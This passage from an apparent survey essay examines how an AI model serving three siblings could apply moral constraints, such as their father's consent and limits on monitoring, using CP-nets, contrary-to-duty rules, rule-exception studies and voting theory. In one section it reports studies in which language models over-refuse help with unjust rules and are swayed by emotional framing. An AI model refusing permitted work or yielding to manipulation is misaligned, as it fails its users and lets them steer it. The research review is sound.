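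| Features | Error of I-CPD | Error of CPMetric | Time for I-CPD | Time for CPMetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 0.69 ms | 0.087 ms |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 1.09 ms | 0.098 ms |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 1.85 ms | 0.100 ms |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 3.16 ms | 0.114 ms |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 4.65 ms | 0.138 ms |

In a second task, the network had to place each distance in one of ten equal intervals. Loreggia and colleagues say its F-score, a measure of accuracy, was above 70% for all sizes, but by their own figures the best version scored 69% with seven features. Random guessing would score about 19%.

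*Metric Learning for Value Alignment* tests how well the network judges which of two nets is closer to a third, a task the paper calls necessary for value alignment. I-CPD was more accurate at every size. With four features, it was right in 92.9% of cases and the best version of the network in 91.8%. With seven features, the figures were 89.9% and 85.1%. Loreggia and colleagues suggest that the network may be less accurate because of the direction of its errors. If it slightly overestimates one distance and slightly underestimates the other, it can get the comparison wrong.

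For the siblings' assistant, saving four milliseconds would hardly be worth the loss of accuracy. The network would be more useful for large nets, but its training requires exact distances, which take exponential time to compute. Loreggia and colleagues hope that a network trained partly on small nets will work on larger ones, and leave this for future work. Random nets are seldom very similar, so most training and test pairs were a moderate distance apart. A strict first threshold would depend on accuracy at short distances, where the network had few examples.

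### Ben passes and Ana fails

Even if the distance is calculated perfectly, a more serious problem remains. Suppose the moral order for the father's records has three independent preferences: getting his consent is better than not getting it, a quick transfer is better than a slow one, and telling him afterwards by phone is better than sending a letter. Ben agrees about speed and the phone call but would rather not ask for consent, because his father always argues. Ana wants to ask for consent but prefers a slow transfer, so that she can check the records, and a letter that her father can keep.

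| | Reverses | Exact distance | I-CPD | O-CPD, consent first | O-CPD, consent last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | consent | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Ana | speed and phone call | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

With a first threshold of 0.5 and the exact distance, Ben's preferences are close enough to the moral order that the assistant does what he wants and sends the records without consent. Ana's preferences are too far from it, so the assistant has to look for a compromise. Suppose it measures the distance between two decisions by counting the features on which they differ, and allows a difference of one from the morally best outcome. Ana's favourite differs on two, so she must accept either a quick transfer or a phone call. Ben's favourite differs on only one, so it would also have passed this test.

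The distance counts reversed pairs and gives each the same weight, however morally serious it is. A driver who agrees with society about everything except running over animals could therefore fall below the first threshold and pass. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* says that ethical priorities should override preferences when the two conflict, but the procedure does not ensure this, because preferences prevail below that threshold.

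The approximations give features different weights, but these weights come from the graph. In I-CPD, a feature's weight doubles with each additional feature that depends directly on it. If the choice between phone and letter affects preferences about the time of day, the wording and the length, that choice counts eight times as much as consent when nothing depends on consent. But people who regard consent as absolute may well think it has nothing to do with the other features.

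A moral order must have gaps if the siblings are to have any choice, but these gaps inflate the distance. Every pair that someone's preferences rank and the moral order doesn't adds at least 0.5 to the total. Suppose there are ten independent features and the moral order ranks only the values of consent. Ana has preferences about all ten and agrees with the moral order about consent, so she never contradicts it, but her exact distance from it is 0.496. If Ben has the same preferences except that he reverses consent, his distance is 0.504. The typical errors of I-CPD and CPMetric are several times larger than this difference of 0.008.

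Counting only the pairs that the moral order ranks fixes this last problem. Ana then scores 0 and Ben scores 1. The score is no longer a distance in the mathematical sense, because it treats the two nets differently, but the procedure never has to measure how far the moral order strays from Ben. The fix does not help in the three-feature case, where the moral order's tables have no gaps. Ben would still reverse only 4 of the 19 ranked pairs, and Ana would reverse 10.

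### Weights and filters

Designers could set the weights themselves. If consent counts ten times as much as either speed or the phone call, a weighted version of I-CPD gives Ben a distance of 10/12, or 0.83, and Ana 2/12, or 0.17. O-CPD with consent first works similarly, because the first feature always outweighs all the others combined.

This gives up a main attraction of CP-nets, which is that nobody has to supply numbers. *Ethics2vec* illustrates the problem with a medical agent that must weigh a patient's life against the cost of treatment, although many people consider such values incommensurable. Weights also have the same flaw as finite penalties. If the designers add nine more minor features to the moral order, Ben's distance falls to 10/21, or 0.48, and his preferences are close enough again. The designers could prevent this by guaranteeing consent a share of the total weight larger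 than the threshold. But only one feature can have such a share with a threshold of 0.5, and at most four can with a threshold of 0.2. A lower threshold protects more features but makes people conform on more trivial matters.

Another reply is to keep a hard constraint alongside the distance. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) combines the two, though to compare different agents' preferences and not for moral purposes. Its measure is the share of single-feature comparisons on which two nets agree. Both nets must have the same graph and the same constraints, and the measure also counts comparisons between outcomes that the constraints forbid, so the constraints have no effect on the result. The experiments measured only running time, so they do not show whether the combination leads to better decisions.

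Testing the distance would require comparing it with people's moral judgements, for example by asking them whether Ben's preferences or Ana's are worse. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) studied people's judgements about when someone may cut in line. They found that a graphical model based on preferences predicted these judgements better than standard machine learning methods. This is evidence that preference models can represent some moral judgements, but the study did not test the two thresholds or the distance between CP-nets.

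For the siblings, a hard constraint on consent would work without weights. Ben would get a quick transfer and a phone call after his father had agreed. The assistant would then have little reason to measure the distance between whole preference orders, which is better suited to Sen's meta-rankings, used to judge people's preferences, than to choosing an outcome. Under the first threshold, Ana must compromise partly because of how she ranks outcomes nobody is proposing, and Ben escapes scrutiny because most of his other preferences are good. The assistant could instead skip the first threshold and check each proposed outcome against the moral order.

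## Broken duties and justified exceptions

An assistant that checks each proposed outcome against a moral order or a list of constraints can usually find an acceptable one. But suppose a fault has already made it send the father's medical records to the new doctor without his consent. A list of forbidden outcomes now rules out every outcome that is still possible, including the one in which the assistant tells him about the mistake. Or suppose the father has collapsed and a hospital needs his records at once. The same list forbids the assistant to send them, although nearly everyone would want it to.

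### Chisholm's four sentences

A *contrary-to-duty rule* specifies what to do once someone has violated another duty. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of commercial contracts, which may require a supplier who delivers late to inform the customer, pay compensation or replace defective goods.

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such rules cause trouble for *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation. His example has four sentences:

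1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic can't preserve both of these features. In this logic, $Op$ ("it ought to be that $p$") means that $p$ is true in every ideal world, where everything is as it should be. With $g$ for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells them", the most literal translation is

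$$O g, \qquad O(g \to t), \qquad \neg g \to O \neg t, \qquad \neg g$$

Jones goes in every ideal world and tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes, so $Ot$ follows. But the third and fourth sentences imply $O\neg t$. Jones would have to both tell them and not tell them in every ideal world, which is a contradiction because the logic assumes at least one ideal world exists.

Changing the third sentence to $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$ removes the contradiction. But since Jones goes in every ideal world, any conditional that starts with "if he doesn't go" is trivially true there. The third sentence then follows from the first, and so does $O(\neg g \to t)$, which is the opposite instruction. Changing the second sentence to $g \to Ot$ is no better, because that sentence then follows from the fact that he doesn't go.

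The logic fails because it only separates ideal worlds from the rest. Once Jones has stayed at home, every world he can still bring about is less than ideal, and the logic doesn't rank them. Hard constraints have the same weakness, since they don't rank the options that violate them.

### Dogs and fences

Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, rank the imperfect worlds with a CP-net. They treat an obligation as a social preference for complying with it, all else equal. Their example, adapted from earlier work in deontic logic, is a town of cat lovers whose mayor, Mary, has introduced five rules:

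- Nobody may have a dog.
- People may have a cat or not, as they like.
- If there is a dog, there must be a fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If there is no dog, there must be no fence.

The third rule is contrary to duty. Under standard deontic logic, Mary could not make fences obligatory for dog owners, because an ideal version of the town has no dogs and therefore no fences. (Calegari and colleagues also count the rule about white fences as contrary to duty. The 2022 paper doesn't, which seems right, because a dog owner's fence violates nothing.)

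In the CP-net, no dog is better than a dog. A fence is better than no fence if there is a dog, and worse if there isn't. Leaving out cats and colours, a series of worsening flips connects all four outcomes. From best to worst, they are:

| Outcome | Rules broken |
| --- | --- |
| No dog, no fence | none |
| No dog, fence | no fence without a dog |
| Dog, fence | no dogs |
| Dog, no fence | no dogs; a fence if there is a dog |

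An owner who won't give up the dog can reach only the last two outcomes, and the net ranks building a fence above not building one. Chisholm's sentences produce the same pattern. Going and telling the neighbours is best, followed by going without telling them, staying at home without telling them, and staying at home after promising to come. Loreggia and colleagues prove that rules of this form always give a consistent net.

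The siblings' assistant could use such a net after sending the records by mistake. Suppose their father should get a notice if he hasn't consented, but not if he has, since then it would only confuse him. Consent is no longer possible, so the assistant should send the notice.

Loreggia and colleagues describe their approach as preferring states of affairs in which people respect more of the rules. But the two middle outcomes in the table each break one rule, and the net still ranks one above the other. This is because the rule against dogs compares outcomes with the same fence, so a fence without a dog ranks above a fence with a dog. As with consent and speed earlier, the parent feature takes precedence over its child, whatever their relative importance.

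This is often reasonable for a primary duty and its repair, but it can be dangerous. Suppose the assistant ought to remind the father to take his evening pill. If it reminds him, it must also warn him not to drink alcohol with the pill, and if it doesn't, it should leave out the warning. The net ranks a reminder without a warning above no reminder, even if taking the pill with alcohol is much worse for him than missing it.

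### What ties and gaps leave unsolved

Mary's rules explicitly allow cats but don't mention bobcats. John wants to keep a bobcat in his garden and thinks he may, while Mary thinks he should have asked first. Deontic logicians call an explicit permission *strong* and the mere absence of a prohibition *weak*. Loreggia and colleagues represent the difference in a *generalised CP-net* (GCP-net), whose tables may have missing or contradictory rows. The strong permission is a tie between having a cat and not having one, and the weak permission is a blank table for bobcats.

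With this distinction, the siblings' assistant could let them choose freely where there is a tie and ask before using a feature that nobody has discussed. The distinction doesn't settle John's dispute with Mary, because they disagree about whether he may do something that the rules don't cover.

Unfortunately, blank tables also leave every outcome with a bobcat unranked against every outcome without one, however much else differs. For example, a house with no animals and no fence breaks no rules, but the net doesn't rank it above a house with a bobcat, a dog and no fence, which breaks two.

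The siblings' moral net has the same problem if it leaves the table for location sharing blank and requires a notice exactly when they share their father's location. If notices stop working, the assistant can either share his location secretly or not share it. The net doesn't rank these options, even though only secret sharing breaks a rule. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps can be hard to fix.

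A tie would connect the outcomes, but it would make the siblings' net inconsistent, as in the earlier example of location sharing and notices. The same would happen in the town if Mary required a sign on every house with a cat and prohibited signs on all others.

Mary's rules would be sensible, and the logic that Loreggia and colleagues start from can accommodate them. In that logic, people may choose either value if neither is better, all else equal. The net represents the two values as equally good, which is a stronger condition. Loreggia and colleagues' conclusion that rules translate into GCP-nets "without loss of semantics" therefore seems too strong.

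GCP-nets support *factual detachment* but not *deontic detachment* when deriving duties. Factual detachment lets us conclude that there must be a fence from the rule "if there is a dog, there must be a fence" and the fact that there is a dog. Deontic detachment lets us conclude that Jones ought to tell them from "Jones ought to go" and "if he goes, he ought to tell them". Chisholm's contradiction comes from using both, so GCP-nets avoid it.

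The restriction matters when duties fall at different times. Jones may have to phone in the morning, before it is settled whether he will go in the afternoon. If he treats going as still up to him, the best outcome is to phone and then go. If he takes it as a fact that he will stay home, he shouldn't phone. The net contains no times and doesn't determine whether he should phone. The assistant faces a similar choice whenever it has to prepare for a step that may depend on the father's consent.

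Rules that offer alternatives are also awkward to encode. In another version of the example, the town tolerates a dog if it has either a fence or a leash. Loreggia and colleagues use two rules, one requiring a leash when there is no fence and the other requiring a fence when there is no leash. These rules make the net cyclic, so comparisons may be slow. The two rules alone also don't rank a dog with both a fence and a leash against a dog with neither. Adding explicit liberties would fix this gap in the ranking.

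### No vehicles in the park

A contrary-to-duty rule assumes that the original duty still applied. If the father is unconscious and the hospital needs his records, the assistant does nothing wrong by sending them. It therefore has no breach to repair, though it should still tell him later. A designer can add a row to the CP-net for this emergency, but has to think of the emergency first.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the general problem in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Awad and colleagues observe that a literal reading might keep out wheelchairs and ambulances, which should obviously be allowed, but admit drones, which might be just as disruptive as cars. People rarely have difficulty deciding such cases.

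In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that laws have to be general, but that no general statement is right for every case. When a law goes wrong, a judge should correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have done if present. Aristotle calls this correction *equity*. Greene and colleagues apply the idea both to rules that produce an unacceptable result, as in the ambulance example, and to rules that don't cover a case because nobody foresaw the circumstances, as arguably in the drone example. They want to clarify how rules and judgement work together in equity before considering how to build it into machines.

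Equity is risky in a machine because it relies on the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace. If the assistant may set aside the rule on consent whenever following it seems unacceptable, the father's protection depends on how well the assistant judges each case. Ben could also get the records by inventing an emergency. Designers could reduce this risk by allowing exceptions to only some rules, or by requiring independent evidence of an emergency, but they would still need to know what makes an exception justified.

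### When people allow cutting in line

Awad and colleagues investigated how people recognise exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. They recruited participants online in 2020 and assigned each one to a line at a deli, for a single bathroom or at airport security. The deli had 12 scenarios, the bathroom 7 and the airport 6, each with a different reason for cutting. Participants said whether it was OK for the person to cut. On a scale from −50 to 50, they also rated how much better or worse off cutting would make the person doing it, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line together. Finally, they rated how likely the situation was.

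The last of the seven ratings concerned *universalization*, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. In the deli case, participants rated how much better or worse off customers would be if everyone in the same situation cut in line.

The paper says that 301 of 407 participants passed an attention check and remained in the analysis. However, the proportions in its appendix fit a sample of 400, so the reported results may include people who failed. Combining the participants who answered the questions in different orders gives these figures for some of the scenarios:

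| Person cutting | Wants the line's main service | Said it was OK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetic at the deli who urgently needs sugar | yes | 89% |
| Deli customer who dropped his spoon | no | 85% |
| Deli customer with questions about a catering order | no | 31% |
| Deli customer who is very hungry after a 24-hour fast | yes | 31% |
| Deli customer who wants a sandwich | yes | 21% |
| Traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | yes | 59% |
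| Traveller whose flight leaves in three hours | yes | 19% |

No simple rule fits these answers. If participants had applied only "don't cut", they would have rejected every request. If they had made an exception only for people who didn't want the main service, they would have accepted the questions about catering and turned away the diabetic. Participants also disagreed with one another, which we would not expect if they all applied a single rule.

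Of all the ratings, universalization correlated most strongly with the judgements. People were less likely to allow cutting in line if they thought everyone would be worse off if others in the same position did it too. Awad and colleagues take this as evidence that people consider what everyone could agree to. But the question was about welfare, so someone who cared only about the consequences of a general practice would answer it the same way. Participants may also have disapproved of someone first and then rated the effects as worse.

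They also conclude that participants generally thought about the burden on others, not the benefit to the person cutting. Their tests support this only within each scenario, where people who rated that benefit higher were not reliably more willing to allow cutting. The differences between scenarios suggest that participants did consider the benefit. Participants were four times as likely to let the diabetic cut as the customer who wants a sandwich, though both want to buy food. The two travellers differ only in how soon they have to leave.

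Awad and colleagues' use of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is questionable. The test compares pairs of related answers, such as two answers from the same person, but each participant saw only one location and answered the questions in only one order. Comparisons between locations or orders therefore involve different people, whose answers don't form pairs. This weakens some of their findings, including that the order of the questions made no difference.

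### SEP-nets

Awad and colleagues turned the results into a *SEP-net*, a CP-net with three kinds of variables. *Scenario variables*, such as the location and the reason for cutting, describe circumstances that the decision maker can't choose and has no preferences about. *Evaluation variables* are estimates of what matters in those circumstances, such as the effect on the last person in line. *Preference variables* are the features of an ordinary CP-net. The only preference variable in the SEP-net for cutting in line is whether cutting is OK.

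An ordinary CP-net can also make a preference depend on the circumstances, if a designer includes them as features with blank tables, but it can't estimate anything from them. A SEP-net has an evaluation function that makes these estimates, which determine which row of the preference table applies. The arrows can also go directly from the scenario to the preference. Awad and colleagues use this direct path to represent a quick, rule-based judgement, and the path through the evaluation function to represent slower thinking about whether to override the rule.

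One version, *SEP-Table*, works in four steps:

1. For each scenario and each rating, it divides participants into four groups, from the lowest ratings to the highest.
2. It records whether most people in each group allowed cutting. A new participant's rating then counts as a "yes" or a "no", depending on the group it falls into.
3. It combines the answers for six ratings, leaving out the benefit to the person cutting, with the location.
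4. It predicts the judgement that was most common among earlier participants with the same combination.

Another version, *SEP-SVM*, replaces the groups with *support vector machines*, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. Awad and colleagues compared both versions with other methods, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They split the data into fifths and tested every method on each fifth after training it on the other four.

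| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SEP-Table | 78.7% |
| XGBoost | 78.7% |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| Ensemble of 100 neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% |

SEP-Table and XGBoost had the same accuracy, and SEP-SVM was slightly behind, although the paper claims that SEP-nets performed slightly better than XGBoost and captured human judgements more accurately than standard methods. SEP-nets did clearly beat the single support vector machine, but that is a weak baseline. Always giving the majority's answer for each scenario, without using the ratings, would be right about 72% of the time, judging by the proportions in the appendix. The standard methods also used settings that nobody had tuned for the task.

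The ratings therefore improve predictions by about seven percentage points. But SEP-Table gets them from the same participant whose judgement it predicts. An assistant would have to make its own estimates of the effects on everyone, and the study didn't test whether it could.

SEP-Table also can't handle the cases that make equity necessary, because its evaluation functions are specific to each reason for cutting and it has none for a reason that isn't in the data. Awad and colleagues hope to capture how people judge unfamiliar situations, but they tested the model only on new answers to familiar scenarios. The test also involved just one preference variable, so it provides no evidence about whether CP-nets are good at representing moral preferences that depend on one another, which is their main purpose.

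Even perfect predictions would only show when people call a breach acceptable, which may differ from when it is acceptable. The difference may be small for cutting in line, since the rule mostly exists for the convenience of people much like the participants, but it matters for the father's privacy. If a survey found that 80% of people would let Ben read the messages to check that his father was taking his pills, it wouldn't follow that Ben may read them. This limit applies to any method that learns constraints from people's judgements. Awad and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they call for particular care in sensitive areas such as health care.

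### Asking what everyone affected would accept

Universalization belongs to *contractualism*, a family of moral views that judge acts or principles by whether people could agree to them. Another contractualist method is *virtual bargaining*, in which someone works out what the people affected would agree to if they could discuss it. For example, you may take some coffee from a colleague's desk if you know she would let you.

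*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes this approach for AI systems. It builds on research into universalization and virtual bargaining by the psychologist Sydney Levine, one of Awad's co-authors. Since real negotiations are slow and expensive, a system would approximate their results, applying a familiar rule where that is good enough and simulating a bargain where it isn't. For the siblings, this has an important advantage over combining the principals' preferences, because their father would be a party to the simulated bargain even though the assistant doesn't act for him.

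How well this protects him depends on the kind of agreement. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, includes a version based on the philosopher David Gauthier, in which self-interested bargainers concede only what they must to get the others to cooperate. The father depends on his children and has little to offer them in return, so he might have to accept a lot of monitoring. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead follows T. M. Scanlon, for whom a principle is justified only if nobody could reasonably reject it. The weight of the father's objection then depends on the reasons behind it, not on what he could withhold from his children.

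Neither version makes simulated consent equivalent to real consent. Ben may sincerely but wrongly believe that his father would agree to the camera, and the assistant may make the same mistake. If the father can answer, the assistant should ask him. Virtual bargaining is more useful when he is unconscious, or when a question is too small to be worth interrupting him.

*PAVE* (2026) gives simulated agents a more direct test for whether to break a rule. An agent estimates how strongly others expect people to follow the rule and how much it would gain by breaking it. It also rates how legitimate the violation would be, considering whether it is necessary and proportionate and whether there are alternatives. In the examples given to the agent, crossing at a red light to escape a severe fire nearby gets a legitimacy score of 92, crossing because of a milder fire much further away gets 18, and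 crossing to save time gets 12.

These questions could help the siblings' assistant. Sending the records to the hospital is necessary if the doctors can't treat the father safely without them, but sending his private messages as well would be disproportionate. The scores are less helpful, because a language model assigns them and can set them too high or too low.

Language models can be too rigid about rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examined requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise without force. Models from seven families declined to help in 75% of responses, even when they had discussed what was wrong with the rule. The cases were synthetic, and a refusal doesn't always reflect a judgment that breaking the rule is wrong.

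Models can also be too easily persuaded. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how far added details moved models towards violating a rule. Most models shifted that way. Averaged across models, the shift for breaking promises was 0.127 when the details concerned consequences and 0.134 when they were emotional. A good consequence may justify breaking a promise, but an emotional description of the same situation usually doesn't. Ben could easily manipulate an assistant that responded equally to both.

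Designers also cannot assume that more reasoning will help models find justified exceptions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared OLMo-3's choices with and without reasoning in cases where following a rule was likely to harm someone. With reasoning, 44 of 258 choices switched directly between following the rule and breaking it, and 42 of those switched to following it. Reasoning mostly moved this model toward following the rule, whereas Awad and colleagues think that slower reasoning helps people see when to override one.

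## Where a constraint enters a group decision

Suppose the siblings have settled any exceptions and agree on the constraint that their father must never be under all three kinds of monitoring at once. The assistant still has to combine their wishes. The constraint can enter as a filter or an extra voter, as described earlier, or through the siblings' own preferences. These three placements can give different results even though nobody disputes the constraint.

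### Voting device by device

The siblings' favourites are the same as at the outset. Each obeys the constraint, but a separate vote on each device breaks it:

| | Location | Camera | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | on | on | off |
| Ben | on | off | on |
| Cai | off | on | on |
| Majority | on | on | on |

Each device wins by two votes to one. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, uses these same ballots to illustrate the *multiple election paradox*, in which nobody voted for the winning combination. Endriss (2015), in *Lifting Integrity Constraints*, gives a similar example of a city that can afford only two of three projects, a museum, a school and a metro. Each voter approves two projects, but all three win a majority.

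The problem comes from splitting the decision into parts. If the siblings voted on complete outcomes and the one with the most votes won, "all three on" would get no votes. More generally, a rule that always adopts somebody's complete favourite can't violate a constraint that every favourite satisfies. But here, voting on complete outcomes produces a three-way tie, and with ten devices it could select only from the siblings' favourites, at most three of the 1,024 possible outcomes. A separate vote on each device at least lets two siblings who agree about the camera decide whether it is on.

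### Which constraints a majority preserves

An aggregation rule *preserves* a constraint if the result satisfies the constraint whenever every ballot does. In *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, Grandi and Endriss write each constraint as a logical formula about yes-or-no features. A *literal* is a feature or its negation, such as "camera on" or "camera off", and a *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or". Grandi and Endriss prove that, for an odd number of voters (at least three), majority voting preserves a constraint if and only if the constraint is equivalent to a set of clauses with at most two literals each.

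If every ballot satisfies a constraint with two literals, the majority outcome does too, because any two majorities of the same group overlap. The group could break the rule "camera off or messages off" only if one majority voted to turn the camera on and another voted to read the messages. At least one person would belong to both majorities, and that person's own ballot would break the rule.

Three majorities need not have a member in common. The siblings' constraint has three literals:

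$$\neg L \lor \neg C \lor \neg M$$

where $L$, $C$ and $M$ mean that location, camera and messages are on. Ana belongs to the majorities for location and camera, Ben to those for location and messages, and Cai to those for camera and messages, but nobody belongs to all three.

Grandi and Endriss show that the same thing can happen with any constraint that needs a longer clause. They start with a combination of three or more values that is forbidden as a whole but allowed if any one value is left open. Each of three voters differs from it on just one feature, a different one for each voter, so every ballot can obey the constraint. But at least two of the three voters match the combination on each feature, so majority voting on each feature produces the forbidden combination. When that combination is "all three on", this construction gives the siblings' ballots.

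| Rule | Clauses | Does majority voting preserve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never the camera and the messages together | one, with two literals | yes |
| If location is on, send the father a notice | one, with two literals | yes |
| At most one of the three devices | three, one for each pair | yes |
| At most two of the three devices | one, with three literals | no |
| At least one of three fall detectors | one, with three literals | no |

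A limit of one device is safe, unlike a limit of two. The siblings could adopt it, but each would then have to give up one of the two devices they want.

Grandi's conclusion that groups should avoid the majority rule for decisions on several issues seems too sweeping, since many moral rules link only two features, such as tracking and notice. But the theorem assumes that every voter complies with the rule, and it doesn't apply as neatly to even numbers of voters, where the result depends on how ties are handled.

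The siblings could also raise the number of votes that a device needs. If each of them obeys the constraint, each switches on at most two devices, so there are at most six "on" votes altogether. All three devices can't pass if the required numbers add up to more than six. For $n$ voters the condition is

$$q_L + q_C + q_M > 2n$$

where $q_L$ is the number of votes that location sharing needs, and so on. If every device needs the same number, three siblings have to be unanimous, because 2 + 2 + 2 is only six. Each device then fails by two votes to one and the father gets no monitoring at all, which may suit nobody. But it is enough to demand unanimity for the messages alone, since 2 + 2 + 3 is seven. The result is then location and camera. It also seems reasonable for the most intrusive device to need the most support.

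Rules that require something need a low quota, unlike rules that forbid something. If all quotas are equal, "at least one of three fall detectors" is preserved only if any one sibling can switch on any detector. Grandi and Endriss show that no single quota can preserve both kinds of rule when the clauses have three or more literals. A designer who wants to protect both the father's privacy and his safety in this way therefore has to set a separate quota for each device.

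### Putting the constraint in each sibling's preferences

If the siblings vote on one device after another, later votes can take account of earlier results. This is *sequential voting*. Suppose their wishes about location and the camera are as before, whatever else is on. Ben and Cai want the assistant to read the messages in most cases, and Ana doesn't. But all three also hold this statement: if location and camera are on, leave the messages unread. They vote in the order location, camera, messages:

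1. Ana and Ben vote for location sharing, so it is on.
2. Ana and Cai vote for the camera, so it is on.
3. The statement now applies, and all three vote to leave the messages unread.

The result is Ana's favourite, and it obeys the constraint. If Ben and Cai drop the statement and want the messages read in every case, the first two votes stay the same, but the third goes two to one for reading the messages. The father is then under all three kinds of monitoring.

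Ben's and Cai's favourites haven't changed. Ben's has the camera off and Cai's has location off, so neither involves the situation the statement covers. An assistant that knew only the siblings' favourites couldn't tell which of these votes to expect. If Ben alone dropped the statement, Ana and Cai would outvote him, so the group keeps the constraint as long as two of the three hold it.

Grandi, Luo and colleagues, in *Aggregating CP-nets with unfeasible outcomes*, identify what the nets must have in common with the constraints for sequential voting to be safe. They call a net *top-consistent* if its best outcome satisfies the constraints. Ben's and Cai's nets pass this test in both votes, so it is too weak here. Two further conditions do more:

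- *Local consistency*: no row of a table prefers a value that turns a permissible partial choice into an impermissible one.
- *Dependency consistency*: whenever the constraints link two features, an arrow in the net links them too.

Grandi and colleagues prove that sequential majority voting returns a permitted outcome if every net meets both conditions and each constraint links only two features. At each step, any value that somebody votes for is permissible given the results so far, so the winning value is too. The siblings' constraint links three features, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the reasoning still works when everyone holds the statement, because each sibling's preference about the messages then depends on both other devices.

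Ben's net can go wrong in two ways. It may contain a row for "location and camera on" that ranks reading the messages above not reading them, which violates local consistency. Or his table for the messages may omit the dependency on the other devices and have a single row that always ranks reading the messages first. That row is harmless by itself, since reading the messages is permissible when something else is off, so someone who checked his tables row by row would not notice the omission.

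Grandi and colleagues also describe a repair for local consistency. A program goes through the tables and reverses every row that leads to a violation, which changes as few rows as possible. The repair is fast if features have two values and constraints link only two features. It is one way to carry out the "fusion" of preferences and ethics that Greene and colleagues proposed but didn't define. For Ben, the repair might reverse only one row, but the assistant would then be casting a vote in his name that he doesn't support. If the assistant is going to overrule him, it would be more honest to tell him that the option is unavailable.

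How many siblings must hold the constraint depends on the language. With CP-nets and a majority vote, two of the three must hold it. Cornelio points out in *Preference reasoning and aggregation over combinatorial domains in uncertain and multi-agent scenarios* that with soft constraints, one may be enough. If a program pools everyone's soft constraints, one person's low grade for a value counts against every outcome that contains it, even if everyone else likes that value. Ana alone could then protect her father. But Ben could block the camera just as effectively because he finds it ugly, since the grades don't record whether an objection is moral.

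### One order for everybody

Sequential voting requires an order $O$ of the features in which nobody's preference about a feature depends on a later feature. A group's nets are *O-legal* if such an order exists. The nets may have different arrows, as long as combining them all into one graph creates no cycle, which a program can check quickly.

Siblings who agree on the constraint can fail this test by wording it differently. Suppose Ana's version is "if location and camera are on, leave the messages unread", and Ben's is "if location and messages are on, leave the camera off". Both rule out the same outcome. But Ana needs to know what was decided about the camera before she votes on the messages, and Ben needs the opposite order. No order suits both, so the siblings have to agree on the wording as well as the rule.

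The order also determines who wins. If all three siblings word the constraint as a statement about whichever device comes last, the results are:

| Last vote | Result | Whose favourite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | location and camera | Ana's |
| Camera | location and messages | Ben's |
| Location | camera and messages | Cai's |

The first two devices each win by two votes to one, and the last has to be left out. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the outcome without voting. The siblings might draw lots for the order. They might also put the messages last because they consider reading them the greatest intrusion, but the constraint doesn't contain that moral judgement.

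### Removing the forbidden outcome

The assistant can enforce the constraint without relying on the siblings' preferences. Grandi and colleagues propose a procedure called *CLA*, which is sequential voting with a check before each vote:

1. Remove every value of the current feature that can't be part of a permitted outcome, given the results so far.
2. Let the voters choose among the values that remain.
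3. Fix the winning value and go on to the next feature.

In the siblings' case, the first two votes switch on location and the camera. Before the third vote, the program removes "read the messages" because no permitted outcome combines it with the other two. The result is again location and camera, but it no longer depends on whether anyone holds the statement about messages.

CLA always returns a permitted outcome if there is one. It takes polynomial time if the individual votes do, the nets are O-legal and the constraints form a tree, meaning that each constraint links two features and the links contain no loops. Otherwise, CLA may have to undo earlier votes. The siblings' constraint doesn't form a tree, but a single rule about three devices is trivial to check.

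The order of voting matters even more when a constraint enters a group decision. Grandi and colleagues observe that every order compatible with the nets gives the same result under sequential majority voting, but this is true only while no constraint removes any values. Suppose all the siblings want both the camera and the messages on, whatever else is on, and the rule forbids having both. Either order is compatible with their nets, but they get whichever they vote on first.

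### When everyone wants what is forbidden

Now suppose that all three siblings want all three devices. If the assistant enforces the constraint, every sibling will prefer the outcome it ruled out to whatever it chooses instead. This violates the *Pareto condition*, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the first ranks higher.

Grandi and colleagues' own example has this structure, because all three voters share a favourite that the constraints exclude. They don't discuss the exclusion as a loss, and for the constraints they have in mind it isn't one. In their motivating case, a couple is buying a car and nobody sells a red diesel, so excluding that option takes nothing from the couple. One could treat moral constraints the same way and apply the Pareto condition only to permitted outcomes, but that would hide the siblings' loss, since they could have had all three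 devices if the assistant hadn't refused.

The refusal can still be right. The Pareto condition is attractive because, when everyone prefers one option to another, nobody seems to be left to complain about getting it. But "everyone" here means the three principals, not their father. If he objects to being under all three kinds of monitoring, the four people concerned have no unanimous preference, and a Pareto condition that covered all four wouldn't require anything.

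This argument depends on whom the constraint protects. A rule might forbid the assistant from ever showing the siblings one another's locations. If all three want to share them, they have a strong case for setting the rule aside, because it exists for their benefit and affects nobody else. A designer should therefore record who can waive each constraint.

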